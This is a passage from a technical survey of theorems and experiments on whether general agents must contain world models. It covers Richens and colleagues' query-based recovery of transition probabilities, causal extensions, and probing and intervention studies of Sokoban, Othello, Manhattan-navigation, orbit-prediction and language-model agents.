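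$$|\hat P - P| \lesssim \delta\sqrt{\frac{\pi P(1-P)}{8N}} + \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac12 + \sqrt{2\pi}\right).$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this limit is 0.127 for 25 trials, which is worse than the first limit. For 250 trials it is 0.014, which is less than half the first limit.

Both formulas limit only the absolute error, which matters for rare events. Suppose one payment in 1,000 charges the customer twice. In 250 payments, the chance of no double charge is 78%, so even a perfect agent would choose "at most zero" over "more than zero", and the procedure would estimate the probability as zero. To detect double charges from the agent's choices, the procedure would need to ask about at least 693 payments, at a depth of 1,387. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goals need not learn rare transitions, but an overseer may care about those most.

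### Goals one step ahead

The bound does not cover agents with goals of depth one, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about them. Suppose an agent is optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state. It needs to know only which action is most likely to lead to the desired states, and this does not limit the value of any single probability. If all actions had the same effects, for instance, every choice would be optimal, whether the desired outcome had a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. No procedure can therefore narrow down any transition probability from such an agent's policy alone, though its choices may show that one action is at least as good as another.

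Counting bits shows why one goal is rarely enough either. If a policy for a single goal depends only on the current state, it is a list with one action per state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the list can carry at most 46 bits. If each action can have five outcomes in each state, the environment has 400 independent probabilities, and 46 bits are too few to record even one binary digit of each.

### Recovering a model that was already there

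Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment of this size, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and then queried them with either-or goals simpler than those in the proof.

All the agents failed completely at some goals that a perfect agent could have achieved. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 for questions of depth 10 to 0.034 for depth 50, then levelled off at 0.031. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155.

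The remaining errors probably come from the agents' own learning. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 combinations of state and action an average of 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations typically gives an error of about 0.03, so the questions seem to have recovered almost exactly what the agents had learned.

But Richens and colleagues built each agent to estimate the transition probabilities from its data and plan with this explicit model. The experiment shows that the questions can recover such a model from an agent's choices, even when the agent is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. It does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires an implicit one.

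### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem does not cover language-model agents, which often choose their words partly at random, or the checkout agent, which sees only a small part of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirements that an agent act deterministically and observe its whole environment.

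An agent that chooses at random may press green on some occasions and blue on others, so the questioner looks for the point at which green becomes the more likely choice. This works only if $\delta$ is below 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin to choose a button, and then pursued that alternative as well as possible, would succeed half the time at every either-or goal. It would never do worse than half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing about the probabilities. For questions about $N$ trials, Cifuentes proves that

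$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 250 trials, the error is at most 0.046, compared with 0.033 for an agent that does not randomise.

The same bound holds even if the agent cannot see the true state. Suppose the agent's screen is blank, so that all states look alike to it. The goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline, so after pressing a button, the agent can act at random and will eventually have charged ten cards. Each payment goes through with the same probability whether or not the agent notices. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, between the green and blue buttons.

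Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, since the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw only a blank screen could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. The theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less than quick success. These remarks also apply to the original theorem. Its proof assumes that the agent can navigate its environment, but extracts information only from the agent's judgement of which alternative is more likely.

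Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. An alternative such as "at most seven out of ten" joins a huge number of possible sequences with "or", but offering the agent a choice between two sequences is enough, for example one successful payment or $q$ failed payments in a row. Suppose payments succeed with probability 0.3. A perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, and one success to four failures in a row (probability 0.24). These two choices show that the probability of success is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer questions, the error shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$. For a fixed $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2, this is faster than the rate in either of Richens and colleagues' formulas, though the result again requires an agent that doesn't randomise.

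### Uneven competence and one-off events

No real agent is equally good at every goal, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) looks for guarantees about one transition at a time. For each transition, it isolates a set of goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition's probability, then examines what an agent's performance on those goals implies about that probability. It also focuses on agents that do very well at short goals, instead of relying on a loose failure rate at extremely long ones. This suits the checkout agent better, because the agent may have accurate expectations about failing tests, which it sees all the time, but poor ones about customers, and a guarantee about the test expectations does not depend on the customer ones.

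Richens and colleagues' proof also requires only part of this, since it uses about $n$ goals for each transition rather than every goal of depth $n$. But these goals are unusual. Coding agents aren't trained, for example, to ensure that at most seven of ten payments go through. An agent could know the probability and still answer badly because it misunderstood the question or planned poorly, and Richens and colleagues note that their method may then underestimate what the agent knows.

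The assumption that every state can be reached from every other excludes much of what an overseer wants to know. The web shop's owner wants to know what will happen to half-completed orders if the agent switches payment providers at noon, but in the live shop that switch happens only once. A goal that requires 250 switches is impossible, so even the best possible agent has no chance of success, and any response satisfies the bound. One could perhaps ask the agent to choose between an outcome of the switch and a lottery with known odds, but that would require a different proof.

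The either-or goals also require the agent to commit with its first action, so it can't experiment first. An agent that began by charging a few cards to find out how often payments succeed would fail these goals, although it might do very well at ordinary work. Testing first is close to Brooks's idea that the world is its own best model. The theorem shows that an agent needs a model to succeed *without* first trying things out. If it gathers evidence first, the information that guides its later choices may be in its history, as the checkout agent's test results are in its context window.

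### Many environments

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The agent's policies determine the model exactly if it is optimal after every change, and approximately if it only meets a regret bound. Wonham also derived a model from success under many parameter values, but required perfect regulation for all of them.

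A causal model contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose the web shop has a queue of unprocessed payments and a warning light. At each step, there is a 1/2 probability that the queue is long and the light is on. Otherwise, the queue is short and the light is off. A long queue might turn on the light, or the light might be part of a safety switch that makes the queue long by holding payments back when the light is on. If none of the agent's actions affects the light separately from the queue, the transition probabilities are the same in both cases. An agent could therefore be optimal for every goal in this environment without knowing which explanation is right.

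Now an engineer forces the light and its switch off. The queue will still be long half the time if it controls the light, but it will never be long if the light controls it. To do well after this change, an agent needs to know the direction of cause and effect. Richens and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They add that transition probabilities contain some causal information. If the agent had its own action for forcing the light off, the probabilities for that action would show which one controls the other.

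Mixtures of environments can reveal exact causal probabilities in much the same way as either-or goals. Let $p$ be the probability of a long queue when the engineer forces the light off. Suppose we tell the agent that, with probability $q$, the engineer will instead make the queue long directly, and we ask it to bet on whether the queue will be long. The overall probability is

$$q + (1-q)\,p,$$

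so a perfect agent starts to bet on "long" when this reaches 1/2. If it does so at $q = 0.375$, then $p = 0.2$.

How much the theorem reveals about an agent depends on the range of changes the agent can handle. If a checkout agent copes with new programming languages and new payment providers, that is no evidence of what it would do if someone tampered with the warning light. The agent must also know which change has occurred, because the theorem assigns it a policy for each one. Richens and Everitt's original result also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine its success, as when a bet on the weather does not affect the weather. This assumption excludes most of what the checkout agent does. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026),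 addresses cases where the decision does affect those variables.

### A model in the policy

The conference poster for Richens, Abel and colleagues' *General agents need world models* carried the slogan "Agents = World models". The paper more carefully describes the model as encoded in the agent's policy, and says the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for any particular purpose, such as planning. In the terms introduced earlier, the theorem establishes an encoded model, but not necessarily a structured one.

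In the payment example, a perfect agent answers blue up to $k = 6$ and green after that. One agent might store the probability 0.7 and calculate each answer, while another might store a list of the answers and look them up. Their policies are identical, so the theorem applies equally to both. Both encode the probability, since anyone can work it out from the point where the answers change. But the second agent has no separate part that represents how likely payments are to succeed, and it could not use its list to answer a different sort of question.

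A defender of structured models could reply that a real agent could not store such lists. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals of depth $n$ grows as a double exponential. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are around $2^{2^{200}}$ goals of depth two, far too many for any table. An agent that could handle all of them would have to compute its answers from something much more compact, and a table of transition probabilities and a planning method would be an obvious candidate.

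Compactness is good evidence against a pure lookup table, but it does not show that the agent has a separate world model. The agent might combine several shortcuts, each suited to one family of goals, and information about payments might be scattered among them. The shortcuts could even disagree, so that the agent acts as if the success rate were 0.70 in one family of goals and 0.73 in another, and still meets the bound for both. A structured world model would give the same prediction whatever the goal. The proof also uses few enough goals to fit in a table, at least in a small environment, so the theorem's conclusion cannot depend on the table being too large.

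The questioner also supplies the recovered model's variables, by naming the states and actions in every question. The agent may divide up the world quite differently. This is less of a problem than it was for Virgo and colleagues' observer, who had to know how the environment works before attributing any beliefs to the agent. The questioner needs a list of states but can learn the dynamics from the agent's answers.

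An agent that is wrong about the world may fail to meet the bound, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee that the recovered probabilities are accurate. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for this case, which assumes that the agent has its own model, possibly a false one, and acts nearly optimally according to it. The same questions then recover the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. This version would be more useful to an overseer who wants to know what an agent expects, but it assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the argument about AI was supposed to prove.

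Some of the theorem's consequences do not depend on where the agent's information about its environment is located. Since a sufficiently general policy determines the transition probabilities, training one must somehow give the agent that information. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. This holds whether the agent uses a lookup table or plans.

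The questions also require no access to the agent's weights, so an outsider could in principle put them to a commercial system. However, the number of questions is a serious obstacle. Finding the switching point among 250 values of $k$ takes about eight questions if the questioner halves the range each time, so the experimental environment, with 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, requires about 16,000. If 40 yes-or-no facts described the state of the web shop, it would have about a trillion states, and the owner could ask about only a tiny fraction of them.

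## What has been found inside trained networks

The theorems about many goals or environments concern policies, so they cannot settle whether an agent has a structured world model. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's activations or test how its abilities carry over to new tasks. Networks without a built-in model are the most useful for this. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment are less useful because they planned with an explicit model.

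### Decoding and intervention

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to work out a fact from a network's activations. For each possible answer $k$, it computes a weighted sum of the activations $g$,

$$l_k = w_k^\top g,$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers train the weights $w_k$ on examples where they know the fact, then test the probe on new examples.

If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a simple form. But the information might have been just as easy to read from the network's input, so researchers often train a second probe on the input for comparison. The network may also not use the information. You could estimate a room's temperature from how far the thermostat's plastic casing has expanded, but the casing plays no part in controlling the heating.

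To test whether a network uses what a probe decodes, researchers change the activations, for example by adding $w_k$ to make the network represent answer $k$, and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

### Plans in a Sokoban-playing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which rewards shaped its choice of moves and it had no explicit model of what would happen next in the game. The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares.

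One set of probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another set did the same for the agent's own steps. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for its square, yet it did far better than probes that read the board directly. The predicted pushes usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

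Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. At every step they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for that route's first move. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, 90% to 99% of interventions succeeded for the agent's own path, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. For the path of a box, the figures were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32%.

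In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network with the same architecture. They found that individual numbers in its memory directly represent moves, such as "a box on this square will go right". If that number is high for one square, the network's weights raise it for the next square to the right, where the box would end up. Other weights extend routes backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

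To check this account, the researchers erased the memory of the 59 channels that represent routes (a channel is one of the numbers stored for every square). The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, had the same kinds of mechanism.

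This is the best evidence so far that model-free training can produce part of a structured world model. The route-extending weights encode where a box goes when pushed in each direction, including on routes that the agent rejects, and the agent uses the resulting plans. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe these weights as part of a transition model. But the probes mainly decode the agent's own future behaviour. Decoding the positions of the boxes and walls would not meet the definition's first condition, because those positions are already in the input.

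It is also uncertain whether the network's predictions are separate from its goals. The same weights are used for levels with targets in different places, but the aim is always to get boxes onto targets. Taufeeque and colleagues think the route channels also act as a rough measure of how good each move is, which would mix predictions with preferences. We don't know whether the same weights would help if the agent had to keep boxes away from the targets.

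### Are intervention tests circular?

Richens and colleagues object that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model "risks circular reasoning". The researcher changes a representation, and if the agent then acts as though the world had changed, the researcher concludes that the representation is part of a world model. But Richens and Everitt derived a causal model from an agent's ability to act well when the world changes, so assuming that an agent has this ability is close to assuming that it has a model.

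In the Sokoban experiment, researchers measured whether the agent responded sensibly. The objection would be serious if they had simply assumed it did. The results could have been different, since random vectors usually failed, as did many of the box interventions in the first layer. An appropriate response to an altered representation is therefore evidence of a model, even if the ability to respond and the model turn out to be nearly the same thing.

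It is harder to tell whether an intervention changes what the agent believes or just tells it what to do. If adding a vector for "down" makes the agent go down, the vector may simply trigger the move. Part of the Sokoban intervention used vectors like this, though the agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. A more convincing test would be to add the representation of a wall to the network's activations, but not to its input, and see whether the agent takes a detour.

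Probes can also lead researchers to the wrong activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes gave weight to channels that only correlated with the agent's plan. Interventions based on a probe for the agent's movement succeeded in 21% of cases, while changing the movement channels directly succeeded in 53%.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering. The first network gave the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of start and destination that were not in its training data.

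Almost every turn the networks produced was legal, but this is a weak test of whether they contain a map. The researchers illustrate why with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

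They therefore looked several turns ahead. Their *compression* test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same directions are possible from there, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. The *distinction* test compares routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are possible in one but not the other. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the turn the network generated with a random legal one.

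| Training routes | Probe finds the location | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction (1 is perfect) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted each network's directions. Even the third network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

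Probes recovered the vehicle's location from the first two networks' activations nine times out of ten, but the networks did not consistently represent where each turn would lead. They encoded a variable but not its dynamics, so a successful probe is not enough to show that a network has a structured world model.

One reply is that the training did not require any more. A driver who only follows shortest routes does not need to know the streets off those routes. The third network, which was trained on much more varied routes, handled occasional detours easily. Variety is the most likely explanation for the difference between it and the second network, which was the same size, but the third network also had nearly three times as much training data. Even so, it treated equivalent routes consistently only half the time. These results do not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because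 the theorem assumes competence at goals with several steps and each taxi ride has one destination.

### Othello boards and legal moves

Some of the best-known early evidence for world models in networks came from the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and decoded the state of the board from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes were enough to decode the board, and that altering the network's representation of the board changed the moves it predicted.

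Later results were more mixed. Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to two of Li's networks. The network trained on artificial games did well, but the one trained on championship games did poorly. When two openings led to the same board, it usually treated them differently.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked instead how a trained network generalises when it learns something new. Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, works as follows for Othello:

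1. Label every possible board 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train the network a little further on a small sample of games with these labels.
3. See which labels it gives to other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels.

A network that generalises from the state of an Othello board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board, and should not consistently give matching labels to games that reach different boards. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not helped. In four other types of network, learning the game raised the first score but lowered the second.

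The networks seem to group together boards that have the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Predicting the next legal move doesn't require distinguishing between such boards, at least at that step. The valve controller was similar in that it distinguished odd hours from even ones but not one odd hour from another.

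These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a network can represent the board and use that representation to predict moves, yet rely on other features when it learns a new task. The Othello networks therefore meet the definition's first condition and show something like use, though only to predict moves, not to choose them. They do much worse on separation from goals, because the board information they encode does not transfer reliably to new tasks.

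### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for many other motions. Vafa and colleagues used this history to test a transformer with 109 million parameters. It learned to predict planets' positions from 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions capture, with 1 being perfect.)

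Newton's mechanics predicts an orbit from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, and trained a copy of the network further on each. They compared the copies' answers with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and their answers often differed when the states were similar.

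They also trained it to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not even depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from the oracle.

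The comparison with the oracle may be partly unfair, because the oracle received the masses directly. The force is proportional to the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's orbit but does make the sun wobble. Jupiter shifts our sun by about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, but the network received positions in steps nearly three times that size. For planets like ours, even a perfect physicist could hardly have worked out the force from this input. But this does not explain why some of the formulas left out distance.

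Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the data format. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that tokens 3,000 and 3,001 stood for neighbouring positions. In the released network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' internal codes with an $R^2$ of only 0.86.

Liu and colleagues instead trained new networks on ordinary numbers and added noise so that small errors would not build up. When a network received the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it received only the last two, probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's next position from Newton's law,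 but too few to fit an ellipse reliably.

The network with the longer memory made better predictions. It had learned Kepler's account of the orbits, and its training did not require it to learn more. Knowing a planet's elliptical orbit is not enough to predict where the planet would go if something pushed it, and a structured world model has to predict the effects of such interventions. This supports the reply that networks learn what their tasks demand, but it also means that excellent predictions are poor evidence of a model that covers interventions.

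The evidence for a Newtonian network is also incomplete, because it comes only from probes. All the simulated suns had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which was in the input. Nobody altered the represented force to see whether the predicted orbit would change. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes planetary networks trained directly to output force, energy and angular momentum alongside positions, so they don't show what a network would learn from prediction alone.

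### A missing test of the internal model principle

The internal model principle makes a more specific prediction about a network's contents than any of these studies tested. A controller that perfectly cancels a daily temperature cycle, and would still do so if its heater were somewhat weaker, must contain a 24-hour oscillator. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether a recurrent network trained to cancel a periodic disturbance contains such an oscillator.

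Two studies of trained networks come close to the setting of Francis and Wonham's internal model principle. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) trains a recurrent network of 100 linear units to follow a target whose movement along each axis is the sum of two sine waves. Like Francis and Wonham's set-up, it has a generator of reference signals, a plant and a controller. *The internal model principle in reservoir computing* (2026) studies a recurrent network whose internal connections are fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The network learns to predict a sine wave and then runs on its own predictions. If training is exact, the network contains an oscillator at the wave's frequency. With finite training data, the match was inexact, and the predictor was unstable for every amount of data shown. This network only predicts a signal, whereas the principle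 is about controllers.

Researchers could test this directly by training a recurrent network to keep a simulated room at a set temperature, with a noisy reading of the error as its only input. Between episodes, they would vary the heater's strength and the size and timing of a daily temperature wave. Once the room had settled, they would hold the error input at zero and check whether the network's activity still cycled every 24 hours. They would also check whether disrupting that cycle impaired temperature control. They could then repeat the experiment with a 12-hour wave, and with a second network that could read a clock and so might not need its own oscillator.

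The sensor noise matters because without noise a network could keep the error small by reacting very strongly to any error, as a high-gain thermostat does. A negative result would show that the theorem is a poor guide to what training produces, but it would not refute the theorem, which assumes perfect regulation that no trained network achieves.

### Language-model agents

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for the values of actions inside three open-weight language models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B). In one task, the agent had to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid within 24 moves. It could see only the four squares next to it, but its input included its earlier observations. The agents often went back and forth between the same squares. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 81% of its attempts and reached the goal in only 13%.

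Probes could decode the known part of the map from the models' activations very accurately. The input text already contained the map's contents, so this alone would not establish a world model. The more interesting probes predicted how far the agent would be from the goal after each possible move, given what it had seen so far. They ranked the moves well even when the agent had to go around a known obstacle, where ranking by straight-line distance to the goal would give the wrong answer.

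But the agents often did not act on this information. Qwen2.5-7B chose a worse move although the probe identified the best one in 58.3% of the positions tested, and the other two models did so in 34% to 38%. Qwen2.5-7B chose the best move when the probe did not identify it in only 1.8% of positions. In a simulated web shop, where the researchers estimated the value of clicking on each product from 40 sampled continuations, all three models chose a worse product than the one the probe correctly identified as best in 40% to 44% of cases. Those probes were less reliable, ordering pairs of products correctly only about 80% of the time.

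Interventions gave similar results. Pushing activations along the direction the probe used to read an action's value had little effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then found a different direction by measuring how activations naturally change when an action's value changes. Pushing along that direction, especially in later layers, made the models more likely to choose the better action. On the grid, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 14% to 30%. The researchers also replaced impossible moves with the highest-scoring valid one, which may account for some of that improvement.

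These models are far weaker than the best current agents, which may make better use of what they represent. The experiment still shows that an agent can contain more information than its choices reveal, as Richens and colleagues warned about their either-or questions. Someone monitoring the checkout agent would have the opposite problem, because a probe might show that the agent "expects" a payment failure when that expectation doesn't affect what it does next.

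The decoded values also fall short of a structured world model because they measure distance from a particular goal and would have to change whenever the goal did. To meet the definition, the agent would need to predict where each move leads, and those predictions would have to stay the same for every goal. Luo and colleagues did not test for such predictions.

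## What a theorem about structured world models would have to assume

Suppose the web shop's owner wants proof that the checkout agent has a structured world model. The owner can find out how often the agent succeeds, how large its network is and how its developers trained it. A useful theorem would show from facts like these that some part of the agent represents the world's variables, predicts the effects of actions, stays the same when the goal changes, and guides the agent's choices. Nobody has proved such a theorem, but we can work out much of what it would have to assume.

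### The agent-like structure problem

In 2022 Wentworth described the theorem that he and others were hoping for. It would show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, then it very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. Wentworth calls this the *agent-like structure problem*.

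Wentworth requires the world model and the search process to be distinct parts that exchange information with the rest of the system only through narrow interfaces. The search process, for example, receives a problem and returns a plan. A proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts does not qualify, and Wentworth gives the good regulator theorem as an example of such a proof. Wentworth also requires the environment to have hidden states. The theorem of Richens and colleagues meets neither requirement, because it concerns an agent's policy in a world that the agent fully observes.

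A disproof would have to meet an even higher standard than a proof, because it has to rule out every realistic way of describing agents and environments, while a proof needs only one. It would not be enough to show that the claim fails when the environment can be any computer program, because the real world is much more regular than an arbitrary program.

Harwood hoped that small changes could turn the internal model principle into a theorem of this kind, but concluded that the principle is not very helpful here. Its conditions are not necessary for agent-like behaviour, since a successful agent may react to observations all the time, which violates error feedback. Nor are they sufficient, since two clocks that agree can satisfy the version Harwood examined, which leaves out internal stability. Harwood also points out that the theorems descended from Conant and Ashby's cover regulators that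 respond to a random world without modelling its dynamics, while the internal model principle covers controllers that model the dynamics without responding to them. A theorem that combined the two would be much closer to what Wentworth wants.

José Faustino, who also studied the principle for this purpose, identifies two gaps. The principle has no measure of how well a controller performs, so it cannot relate better performance to more structure. It also does not require the controller to affect the outside world. The controller's law is unique only on target, so Faustino goes too far in adding that this uniqueness leaves only one policy to consider. A pursuer that waits for its target and one that chases it follow the same law on target but have different policies.

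A theorem that avoided these problems would need something like the following six conditions.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Varied goals or environments | A constant response or a fixed routine is enough |
| 2. Room for error and hidden states | No trained agent qualifies |
| 3. Limits on memory and computation | A lookup table is enough |
| 4. A world with separable, reusable parts | The world has no structure for a model to capture |
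| 5. Training that favours compact or modular solutions | Training may find a tangle of shortcuts that works just as well |
| 6. A definition of structure that the premises do not contain | The conclusion repeats the premises |

### Varied goals or environments

The reversible heating and cooling unit kept its room at 20 degrees with one constant response, and the valve's controller needed only two states to follow a 12-hour clock. Wonham, Wentworth, and Richens and colleagues all exclude such cases by keeping one thing fixed while another varies. Wonham fixes the controller's rule while the parameters vary, Wentworth fixes the regulator's memory while the tasks vary, and Richens and colleagues fix the agent's policy while the goals vary. The fixed part must therefore contain enough information to handle every variation.

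The coin-toss example from *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* shows how much a fixed routine can leave out. In the full version, the agent can reset the hidden state or leave it alone, and a noisy sensor reports the state after each action. If the sensor is right 80% of the time, one report of "1" after a reset makes the odds of state 1 four to one. If the agent then leaves the state alone, a second report of "1" makes the odds 16 to one, and a third makes them 64 to one. The agent could do this for any number of steps, so a complete model of the environment has to distinguish infinitely many degrees of belief.

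Suppose the agent always leaves the state alone for one or two steps between resets. It never gets more than three reports on the same state, so only seven degrees of belief can arise. A finite model therefore describes everything that happens between this agent and its environment, although no finite model describes the environment itself. To force the agent to learn more, we would have to give it goals that sometimes require leaving the state alone for longer.

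Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, tested Wentworth's problem with examples of systems that steer distant things without an obvious world model. His examples were a nuclear bomb, which rearranges everything for miles around, a virus, which can make people all over the world cough, and a computer running a script that could exploit an unknown operating system flaw to take over thousands of other machines.

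Most of the replies asked for more variety. The bomb does the same thing wherever it explodes. The virus works until people develop immunity or vaccines. The script works until someone fixes the flaw it exploits, whereas an agent with a world model could look for another flaw. One participant suggested a thermostat that could hold a room's temperature even if a hostile civilisation were trying to cool the room.

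Another reply was that computers hardly ever contain such a script unless a person wrote it, and people have world models. Flint answered that a person is even less likely to arise by chance than the script. Natural selection was the hardest of Flint's examples. Over many generations, it can spread a species across a continent and adapt it to conditions there. DNA carries information about the environment, and selection resembles very short-sighted planning, but it is hard to say whether these amount to a world model and a search process.

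### Room for error and hidden states

Theorems about perfect agents don't apply to trained ones, but a theorem that allows too much error may also cover agents that know nothing, such as one that answers every either-or question by tossing a coin.

Nayebi tolerates error by limiting an agent's average shortfall over many tasks instead of its worst one. Each task is a bet on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. If the event has probability $p$, let $m = |p - \tfrac12|$. An agent that bets on the less likely side with probability $w$ falls short of the best possible success rate by the fraction

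$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For $p = 0.8$, the shortfall is $0.75\,w$, so an agent with a shortfall of 3% bets on the wrong side 4% of the time. When $p$ is close to 1/2, we can infer little from even a small shortfall about which side the agent favours.

The bets in Nayebi's theorem are about events the agent would observe, so the theorem avoids the oddity Cifuentes noticed, in which an agent with a blank screen seemed to need knowledge of states it could not see. If all futures look the same to an agent, the theorem does not require it to tell them apart.

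Suppose two histories of the checkout job both end with the message that all tests passed. In one, the agent had earlier put the payment system into test mode, so money from the next order will arrive with a probability of only 10%. In the other, the probability is 90%. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet the same way in both, and its average shortfall will be at least 44%. Nayebi's general result is

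$$\bar\delta \ge \frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average shortfall, and $q$ is how often the memory merges two histories that require opposite bets, with both probabilities at least $\gamma$ away from 1/2. If $\gamma = 0.4$ and the average shortfall is 1%, such merges occur in at most 2.3% of cases.

A simple bet shows only whether a probability is above or below 1/2, even if the agent is perfect. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. With $K$ lotteries whose odds are evenly spaced, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average shortfall. With ten lotteries and an average shortfall of 0.1%, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.07.

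This method suits one-off events because it doesn't require repeated trials. The shop's owner could ask the checkout agent to choose between a lottery and a bet that no orders will be lost if it switches payment providers at noon. But the bound applies to the average over many histories and bets, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer to any particular question is accurate.

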